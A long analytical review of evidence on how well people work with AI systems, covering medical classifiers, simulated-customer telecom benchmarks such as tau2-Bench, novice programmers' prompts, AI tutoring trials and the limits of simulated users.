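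Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to radiologists mistakenly giving the classifier too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both relied on the same image. If a radiologist and a classifier both flag disease because of the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. In the researchers' mathematical model, overlooking the shared evidence can make the classifier's advice harmful, while giving the advice too little weight only reduces its benefit.

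The radiologists' assessments added information to the classifier's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.85 alone, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' assessments scored 0.88. Because the radiologists did not combine the two well themselves, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to assign most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The classifier dates from 2019, but a more accurate one would not necessarily correct these mistakes.

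### When people improve on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The results are given as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

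Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the pattern. The AI was equally accurate in both, and the researchers recruited participants for both from the same group.

| Task | AI alone | Unassisted | Assisted | Interaction gap | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 4 points | 14 points |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | −17 points | 9 points |

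Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. An untrained person with a medical or legal problem is more like the participants who judged hotel reviews, a task at which the AI was better than they were. As models improve, this will be true of more tasks, and the interaction gap may widen even while the uplift grows.

The pattern is an average over very different experiments, most of which involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant.

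The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, they did worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache often gets no such feedback, or gets it too late to learn from it.

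Being able to check the source may also help. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with an assistant that searched a document before replying, and they could also read the document themselves. They did significantly better than the assistant did on its own with all three model sizes tested. Participants said they preferred to use only the assistant for 66% of questions and both the assistant and the document for 25%.

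### Skill at working with a model

Some people get more out of a model than others, and Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, propose a way to measure the difference. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

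Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. In their model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Because the method accounts for difficulty, someone who happened to get easy questions does not appear more skilled.

They applied it to data from 667 people and found that the two abilities were distinct. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b by 23. People who were weaker alone gained the most, but those who were stronger alone still had the best results with AI. The tasks were in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, according to Envisioning's *Human-AI Synergy* (2025). *ChatBench* used the same subject areas and both models, so this is probably a new analysis of the same data and not independent evidence.

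Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" to mean uplift, an improvement over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues use it only when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A gain of 29 points over people working alone is therefore compatible with the finding that *ChatBench* users did worse in mathematics than GPT-4o alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that comparing people with and without AI cannot show whether the AI supplemented what they knew or replaced it.

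People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. This skill may matter more for getting good answers from the AI than for using them. Someone who realises which facts the model lacks will supply them, and Riedl and Weidmann found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with how well the user was taking the AI's perspective at that moment. Their score for working with AI does not separate the ability to obtain a good answer from the ability to recognise one.

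## Technical support, where the user must also look and act

A chatbot that helps with a faulty phone usually cannot see or touch the phone. The user has to read the status bar, change a setting and report the result, and the chatbot bases its next instruction on that report. In the medical and legal studies, users supplied facts and then made a decision. In technical support they also have to carry out the instructions, often over several steps, and a mistake can happen at each one.

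Suppose the chatbot has found that the phone owner's problem is a wrong access point name, and asks the owner to correct it and then load a web page.

| What the owner has to do | What can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the instruction | The owner thinks "access point" means the Wi-Fi router | The owner restarts the router |
| Change the setting | The owner types the new name but leaves the screen without saving it | The old name stays in place |
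| Check the result | The owner tests the phone at home, on Wi-Fi | The page loads although mobile data still fails |
| Report the result | The owner writes "works now" | The chatbot ends the conversation too early |

If a person completes and reports each step correctly 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. For 12 steps it is about 54%. These figures assume that nobody notices a mistake. Let p be the chance of getting a step right the first time, r the chance that the user or the chatbot notices and repairs a mistake, and n the number of steps:

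Chance that every step ends up right = (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

Repairing half of the mistakes raises the six-step figure from 74% to 86%. Mistakes should be easier to repair here than in medicine, because a user whose phone still has no signal knows immediately that something is wrong.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, since someone who cannot find one menu will probably struggle to find the next. Suppose half of all users never make a mistake and the other half, the beginners, get each step right 90% of the time. The average across all users is still 95% per step, which can look acceptable, but the beginners complete all six steps only 53% of the time.

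### A phone that the model cannot touch

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the user has to act. Most of the team worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The model under test works as a support agent for a phone company, and GPT-4.1 plays the customer. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the customer's account. The customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. For example, the agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode.

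This arrangement is formally a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The agent and the customer act in a shared environment, each sees only part of it, and a single reward depends on the outcome. On each turn, one of them either sends a message or uses a tool. The agent never sees the output of the customer's tools, only what the customer writes about it. A program then checks the final state, such as whether the phone has service, so even a pleasant conversation scores zero if it doesn't fix the problem.

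To build the tasks, the researchers used a program to combine small faults, such as a badly seated SIM card, in 2,285 ways, and then selected 114 of the combinations. The phone has no service in 29 of these, which take an average of 2.3 actions to solve. Mobile data fails in 36, which take an average of 4.3, and the customer cannot send picture messages in 49, which take an average of 6.0. The longest solution takes 12 actions.

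In one published example, a customer's phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the customer can see any signal bars. The customer checks the network status, which also shows that the SIM card is invalid, but answers only the two questions, so the agent does not learn about the card until it asks in a later message. When the agent controls the phone itself, it sees the whole output at the first check.

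### Success with and without the customer

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To separate problems of reasoning from problems of working with the customer, Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini under three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent starts with | Who operates the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The customer's first message | The customer |
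| No user | A written summary of the problem and the goal | The agent |
| Known plan | The correct sequence of actions for both sides | The customer |

Removing the user raised success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, to roughly 52% and 67%. Both models still failed many tasks even when they had complete control. Giving them the plan in advance also helped, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out the solution was another difficulty. A more detailed troubleshooting manual helped slightly in the normal and no-user conditions but lowered scores when the agent already had the plan, perhaps because the two sets of instructions together confused the agent.

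The drop between the no-user and normal conditions resembles an interaction gap, with a simulated user in place of a person. In the published example, the written summary adds little to the customer's first message. Both describe a phone that shows "No Service" and cannot make calls. Most of the drop on a task like this must therefore come from having to work through the customer.

Success fell as the number of required actions rose. In the normal condition, where a user took part, it was close to zero for tasks with more than seven actions. When the models operated the phone themselves, success rose by 30 to 40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones. The gain was smaller on long tasks because the models failed most of them even without a user, so it does not show that customers are easier to guide through long repairs.

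Barres and colleagues also randomly assigned each task an "easy" persona (a description of the customer), a "hard" persona, or none. The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows common phone functions and gives detailed feedback on every instruction. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who does not understand terms such as "APN" (access point name), shares information only when asked, and worries that rebooting the phone will delete family photos.

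Agents tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. But they did no better, and sometimes worse, with a customer who had no persona than with the hard one, which is odd if the personas mainly vary technical skill. The easy customer's detailed feedback may matter more than technical skill, since a customer without a persona isn't told to give it. Each persona also had its own set of tasks, about 38 if the split was even, so differences in task difficulty could have affected the comparison.

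### Mistakes that the simulated customer does not make

The simulated customer has instructions to use a tool only when the agent asks, to perform one action at a time and never to invent a result. To turn off airplane mode, it calls a function with that name and the setting changes. It does not have to find the right menu or recognize the airplane mode icon. The hard persona makes the customer sound flustered, but the functions still work the first time.

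Reviewers found customer errors in 8 of 50 telecom conversations, and in 3 of the 50 (6%) the error prevented a solution. If that rate is typical, such errors could explain at most a third of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop. The rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating with a customer who mostly does what the agent asks. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between experts and novices, so it can't measure how much more success would fall with real beginners.

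### Near-perfect scores in 2026

The best models now solve almost every telecom task. In November 2026, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a table of independent test results, with 99.1%, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash with 98.8%. A score of 99.1% is equivalent to failing one of the 114 tasks, so removing the user could add less than one point to the two leading models' scores. When dealing with a simulated customer, these models therefore show almost none of the drop that Barres and colleagues measured in 2025.

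Some of the improvement on tests like this may come from the customer's side. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on a Korean model, includes telecom scores for the same agents with two different models playing the customer:

| Support agent | GPT-4.1 as customer | GPT-5.1 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | 65.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 20.5% | 24.2% |

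Switching to the newer simulated customer raised HyperCLOVA's score by 27 points, a larger gain than either model in the original experiment got from removing the user. GPT-5.1's score hardly changed, and the top two models swapped places. *Rufus-Air* (2026) made a similar comparison with four agents and three simulated customers. The agents' ranking in telecom stayed the same, but all four scored highest with the newest customer, Claude Sonnet 5. Scores from different years are therefore comparable only if the same model simulated the customer.

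A model that scores 99% can diagnose these faults and give usable instructions to a customer who reads the screen accurately and performs the right action, but the score does not measure what happens when a caller changes the wrong setting and reports success. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) put real people in the customer's place on retail and airline tasks, but those tasks do not require the customer to repair a device.

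The newer tests are harder, but mostly for reasons other than having to guide a user. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test in its overall index with a banking test that separates the leading models better. The banking test comes from Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March, which also corrected errors in the older tasks. An agent has to search 698 company documents and carry out the right procedure. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, and success reached only 40% when the agent received exactly the documents it needed. Much of the difficulty lies in understanding and applying the bank's rules, so these failures are weak evidence of how well a model guides a person.

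A voice version is closer to a real support call. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, a simulated customer with a synthetic voice speaks over background noise and a poor connection, and sometimes interrupts. The best voice agent's success rate rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents on the same 278 tasks. Failures often began when the agent misheard a name or email address and could not verify the customer's identity. The voice test adds mishearing, but a language model (GPT-4.1) still decides what the caller says and does.

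### People describing faults and following instructions

Real requests for help with a device are often much less complete than the simulated customer's. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 questions about phones, tablets and apps from 27 people aged 60 to 87. They classed 24 as incomplete, most often because the person had not named the device, the operating system or the app. Some people used words that could mislead a helper, such as "power going off" for a locked phone and "screen going dark" for dark mode.

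The researchers tested 48 of the questions between December 2024 and March 2025. A Google search with the original wording found a correct solution for 35% of them. GPT-4o then asked up to three follow-up questions per problem, received answers taken from the person's earlier conversation with a helper, and rewrote the question. A search with the new wording found a correct solution for 69%, and GPT-4o's own solutions were also correct for 69%. The rewritten questions had both new facts and clearer wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

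In a separate test, 34 other older adults looked at GPT-4o's correct solutions and judged that they could follow 94.7% of them. They did not carry out the steps, however, and a person can understand an instruction to open the display settings but still be unable to find them.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people could act on a model's instructions. In a browser game, participants helped a robot by driving it with the keyboard, connecting its parts or fetching an object. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote one request for each of eight situations, and 70 people tried to carry them out. Half of the participants could see reference information, such as the names of the parts or what each key did, while the other half saw the same requests without it.

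People with the reference information succeeded in 73.9% of trials, compared with 57.5% for those without it. These groups are called experts and novices in the study, but they differed in what they saw on screen, not in their training. Participants without the information did best with requests from Claude Haiku 4.5 (63.5%) and worst with those from Claude Sonnet 5 (51.0%). With only eight requests per model, a few well-chosen phrases could explain the difference.

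An earlier part of the study, in which people wrote the requests, suggests why some instructions failed. These are the success rates for connecting two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak":

| How the request identified the parts | With part labels on screen | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Name and visible description | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible description only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

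A name doesn't help much if the reader can't tell which object it refers to. A phone owner told to "edit the APN" has the same problem, and may do better with a description of where to tap and what the screen should look like. The writers chose their own wording, so the requests with descriptions may also have been better in other ways.

These results may overstate the difficulty of a normal support conversation because participants could not ask questions, and some may not have tried hard. In the trials with model-written requests, participants submitted 206 of 556 workload questionnaires with every answer at its starting position. *τ²-Bench* has the opposite limitation, since it allows a full conversation but its customer rarely makes mistakes. A better test would have real people repair real devices while talking to a current model, and would also test the model on the same faults without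 a user.

### Evidence from customer service

Most large field experiments on customer service concern purchases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024, with 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent talked to customers and handled suitable cases under a worker's supervision. Workers who took over problems beyond the AI's abilities maintained service quality. Takeovers were less effective once the customer had expressed frustration, partly because workers' effort differed between the two kinds of takeover.

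The timing of a handover could matter at least as much in device support, where a customer may have tried several useless fixes before a person takes over. But the Taobao agent could carry out service tasks itself, so its results are weak evidence about customers who have to repair something by following instructions. In another experiment at Taobao, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the AI diagnosed problems and proposed solutions to human workers, who then dealt with the customer, so untrained users never talked to the model.

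There appear to be no independent published figures for how often customers fix a device with a current chatbot or have to contact the company again. Companies' own resolution rates are hard to interpret because they depend on what counts as resolved. In an example from *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for testing agents with simulated users, a user cannot start a practice test because the launch button is missing. The agent suggests switching browsers. The user replies that the browser is not the problem, and the agent, without asking about their account or order, tells them to fill in a contact form. A company that counted every chat without a human takeover as resolved would include this one.

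Repeat contacts would reveal some of these failures, but not those of customers who give up or get help elsewhere. Many of the older adults in the study by Sharifi and colleagues first asked family members or other trusted helpers, and contacted the researchers only if the problem remained. If people instead ask a relative after a chatbot has failed, the company may have no record that the phone still didn't work.

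## Tutoring and beginners' programming, where the user cannot yet frame the question

To ask a good question, a pupil often needs the knowledge they are trying to learn. Suppose a pupil thinks that adding fractions means adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and asks a chatbot how to simplify 2/5. The correct reply is that 2/5 is already in its simplest form. But the pupil still misunderstands how to add fractions, and the chatbot has no sign of this because the message leaves out the original sum.

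A chatbot can also do too much. If the pupil pastes in the whole sum, the chatbot replies 5/6, and the pupil can copy this down, get full marks for the exercise and learn nothing. Studies of tutoring therefore need to measure more than the uplift during practice. They also need a later test that every pupil takes without AI:

Learning effect = later test score after practice with AI − later test score after practice without AI

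The uplift can be positive while the learning effect is zero or negative.

### Beginners' prompts for code

Programming is convenient for studying how well beginners describe what they want, because a computer can check whether the resulting code works. For *StudentEval*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 students at three American universities and colleges who had completed one semester of Python and no later course. For each problem, students saw a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of what it should return, then described the function in English. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, received the description but not the examples. Students saw which examples the code got wrong and could try again or move on.

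The 48 problems came mostly from first-semester course material, so the students should have been able to write the code themselves. For every problem, an expert's description had already led Codex to a working solution. The students' first descriptions worked in 187 of 637 cases (29%), and they solved another 185 after revising, for a total of 58%. The interaction gap was about 42 points, measured against the experts' 100%. This gap may be somewhat inflated, because the experts could have rewritten their descriptions until Codex solved the problem.

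Babe and colleagues then gave the students' first and last descriptions to five other models available in 2023. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark with expert-written prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.1% and StarCoderBase, an open model, scored 30.4%. On the students' descriptions, their averages work out to roughly 24% and 26%, so GPT-3.5's lead disappeared. The two benchmarks also contain different problems, so who wrote the prompts may not be the only reason for the change.

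### Missing facts or clumsy wording

Students who took part often blamed their own vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts to test whether the problem was wording or missing information.

One task was to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained to Codex that the function would receive a list of lists and a tax rate. It should multiply the second and third items in each inner list, add up the results, and multiply the total by the tax rate plus 1. For six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50, with 7% tax, this gives 15.4401. The code failed because the expected answer, which the student could see from the start but Codex could not, was 15.44. It passed once the student added that the function should "shorten it to two decimal places".

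To test the effect of wording, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped technical terms in 953 prompts for alternatives that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". Two versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, then wrote code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one produced no statistically reliable improvement. A few swaps in the other direction lowered success. For example, the models did worse when a list was called a "set", probably because a set is a different data type in Python.

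Experts listed the facts that each description needed and followed 303 sequences of attempts. A student's last prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every fact and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Students who kept getting the same wrong output were usually missing a fact. They could see from a failed example that something was wrong, but not what to add, and three-quarters of their edits only reworded what they had already written. They eventually succeeded in 30% of these sequences, compared with 72% of the others.

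The evidence on wording is stronger than the evidence on facts because Lucchetti and colleagues changed the wording themselves but only observed which facts the students included. They also compiled the lists of facts partly from successful prompts, so some of the link between including those facts and succeeding comes from how the lists were made. In one *StudentEval* problem, the function had to turn numbers into letters and start a new string at each −1. Two students mentioned the −1 rule, but one student's step-by-step description worked 80% of the time and the other's description never worked.

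No published study appears to have rerun these prompts on a model from 2026. A current model would probably round a grocery bill without being told, but the prompt would still have to state an arbitrary rule such as the one about −1. In a newer study of students' prompts, *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026), a reasoning model completed a navigation task without a penalty for 55.7% of its prompts, compared with 18.7% for a non-reasoning model. Students more often dictated a complete route to the non-reasoning model, so differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap.

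### Higher practice scores and lower test scores

A prompt that produces working code does not show that its writer has learned any programming. The best-known experiment on this problem was in mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) reports a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

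One group practised without AI, one could use GPT-4 freely, and one used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 that gave only hints | 127% more | No difference |

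Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look successful. The restricted version more than doubled the number of practice problems pupils solved, but its users did no better on the test than pupils who had worked alone. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used unrestricted GPT-4 as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils also overestimated how much they had learned.

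It is less clear why the restricted version did not improve learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them the answers. Current models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. More accurate answers would make a chatbot better to copy from, but would not by themselves give pupils a reason to work the answers out.

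### Pupils who rarely ask for help

A tutor that only gives hints depends on pupils to ask for them. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that provides online lessons and exercises, launched such a tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023 with early access to GPT-4. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual teaching, which often included other practice software.

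Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics per school year. Khanmigo may have contributed little to this, because the gain per hour of practice, about 0.0072, was within the range that an earlier study found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. That study found a gain per hour of 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best.

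Message logs from the second year cover 563 pupils. Almost all of them (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. This is what they sent:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's own question | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
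| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo's questions may have required only a number. Still, only about one message in seven contained a question or a thought of the pupil's own. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils used it.

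Khan Academy's staff have described the same problem. Its founder, Sal Khan, called Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Kristen DiCerbo, its chief learning officer, said in the same article that "students aren't great at asking questions well". A geometry teacher in Indiana said that Khanmigo does not necessarily help pupils who haven't engaged enough to know what they are looking for. DiCerbo told Education Week (2025) that many pupils answer Khanmigo with "I don't know", and that one answered "Bro, IDK".

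A silent pupil may not know what to ask, may not care, or may prefer to try again alone, and the logs do not show which. Khan has also emphasised motivation. In a Stanford study of an AI reading tutor, researchers randomly assigned pupils to work alone or with a trained helper who could encourage them, as Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes. Pupils were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Oreopoulos and Low note that the helpers increased use but did not raise achievement. Use was so low, however, that the study is a weak test of what motivated pupils could learn.

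Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan writes that pupils no longer have to recognise that they need help and know how to ask for it, because Khanmigo prompts them to explain their answers. It also receives data on the skills each pupil has mastered, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, which announced a rollout to partner districts in summer 2026. There appear to be no trial results for the new version yet.

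### Tutors that do not wait for a question

In some trials with better results, students did not need to ask for help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi. They tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve or change.

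LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that usually leads to that answer. In the fraction example, this would mean telling the model that the pupil had added the tops together and the bottoms together. The pupil did not have to start the conversation or describe the problem.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
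|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over a written hint shrank from about 28 points on the original question to 10 on the next topic. The 10-point figure is the better measure of learning because pupils had to solve a new problem. The comparison with human tutors is less certain, since the 95% credible interval for the 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4. Supervisors left only 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, for example when its questioning had gone on too long and was frustrating the pupil. Factual errors were rare, with five in 3,617 drafts.

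In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested an AI tutor without human supervision on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. The tutor sat beside each exercise on their platform, NUMI, and guided pupils through their mistakes. The researchers compared this with the same platform without AI. Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so copying one answer was not enough to advance.

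Pupils with AI completed fewer questions but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, among pupils who had to give three correct answers in a row during practice, those who had used AI scored about three points higher on a question from the first exercise they had practised. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on the matching question from a topic they had not practised.

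Other designs took different decisions away from the learner. With Tutor CoPilot, the pupil talks to a human tutor, who receives suggestions from a model. Oreopoulos and Low report that pupils' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points and that the least experienced tutors benefited most. *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* (Needleman, 2026) describes a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot, but for one of the two groups an algorithm chose the next practice problem. That group did better on a final exam without AI. "Students usually don't know what they don't know," one of the researchers, Chung, told The Hechinger Report. The trial shows the value of choosing suitable problems, but it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped, because both groups had it.

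Two trials that Oreopoulos and Low summarise found larger effects. At Harvard, an AI tutor built for a physics course roughly doubled students' learning gains compared with an active-learning class, on a test immediately afterwards. In Ghana, two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations across eleven schools. Both trials gave learners a structured lesson or a scheduled session, rather than a chatbot to use when they had questions.

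The broadest evidence comes from university teaching. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design AI tools for their own classes and randomly assigned the classes to start using them immediately or a term later. The study covered 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026, mainly in applied science and mathematics courses. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

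Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer. Many also provided practice questions or coaching tied to the course. The trial was too small to show which of these features mattered, and the exam analysis included only 44 class-terms from the experimental period. The result makes it hard to argue that AI generally harms learning, but it is little evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects a student who opens it the night before an exam.

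### Tutoring benchmarks without pupils

Most tests of AI tutors do not measure learning. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring systems and found that 87.5% assessed the quality of the teaching, for instance by rating whether a reply identified the pupil's mistake, while 38.6% measured any later result for the learner or the task. They also report that problem-solving skill and teaching skill do not rise together on MathTutorBench, which tests both. A high score on mathematics questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will teach mathematics well.

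*CSTutorBench* (2026), a typical benchmark of teaching quality, tested 11 models on 17 set questions about programming robots with visual blocks, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading the replies. Every model scored at least 94% for suitable vocabulary, but accuracy about what the blocks do ranged from 41% to 94%. Such a test can show that a tutor gives pupils false information. But every item starts with a prewritten question, whereas the median pupil in Tennessee sent no message in most sessions where they made a mistake.

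Simulated pupils allow a longer conversation, and developers also use them to train tutors. *StudentSim* (2026) describes one approach, in which the tutor is rewarded when a model playing the pupil can solve the problem after their conversation. This could reward a tutor for teaching a pupil whose mistakes are unlike those of real pupils. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated replies with what real pupils had written at the same point in Eedi chats. When the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 with various instructions made the same one only 2% to 3% of the time, and the best model trained on real chats did so about 8% of the time. This is a strict test, since another real pupil might also have made a different error, but a tutor's main job is to respond to the particular error a pupil makes.

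No published study appears to have scored several tutors on a benchmark and then checked whether the higher-scoring ones produced better results on pupils' later tests. The LearnLM trial, which used real pupils, gives a reason to doubt that they would. LearnLM and the human tutors were less than two points apart on pupils' second attempt at the same question, and a possible difference appeared only on the next topic. A simulated pupil's success immediately after a chat corresponds to that second attempt, so measuring it could miss such a difference.

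## Simulated users and how well they stand in for people

Recruiting people for a test takes time and money, so many evaluators use substitutes for untrained users. Some alter the wording of prepared questions, and others have a language model play the user in a conversation. Researchers have only recently begun to compare these substitutes with real people on a large scale, and the results so far are mostly discouraging.

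### Five substitutes for an untrained user

| Method | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altered question | Take a curated question and add typing errors, remove facts or make the wording vaguer | The evaluator chooses the errors, and the user cannot reply |
| Facts on a schedule | Split a curated question into pieces and send them one at a time | Every fact arrives eventually, even if the model never asks |
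| Rules with an error model | Give a program a goal, a list of things to say and a rate of mistakes | Someone has to write the rules and estimate the rate |
| Persona prompt | Tell a general-purpose model who it is and what it wants | The model keeps its knowledge and the habits of an assistant |
| Trained user model | Train a model on the human side of real conversations | The model tends to stray from the task |

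Altering a question takes the least work of these methods. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine kinds of change to 61 synthetic cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Each cancer case paired a question with a patient summary that GPT-4 had generated. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med, all from 2024 or earlier. The models changed their advice about managing the problem at home 7.0 percentage points more often when the question had typing errors, 9.8 points more often when its wording was uncertain and 12.9 points more often when its wording was dramatic. Some of the new advice about managing at home was worse, and errors that gave the patient too little care rose by 5.9 points with dramatic wording.

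Another model wrote the uncertain and dramatic versions, and the dramatic ones were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so more than style may have changed. Clinicians may also react to style, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or writing style changed. Summaries written by a model changed clinicians' decisions but not the models'.

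Other alterations change the content. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) removed information from medical exam questions or added confident wrong opinions. GPT-4o handled the missing information well, but the wrong opinions made it less accurate. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one part may do less harm than an omission in a patient's short message.

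These experiments measure how much an error matters when it occurs. To estimate the effect on users, an evaluator also needs to know how often people make the error:

Expected loss = Σ (frequency of the error × fall in the score when it occurs)

This sum assumes that the errors do not make each other worse. Most studies of altered questions estimate only the fall in the score.

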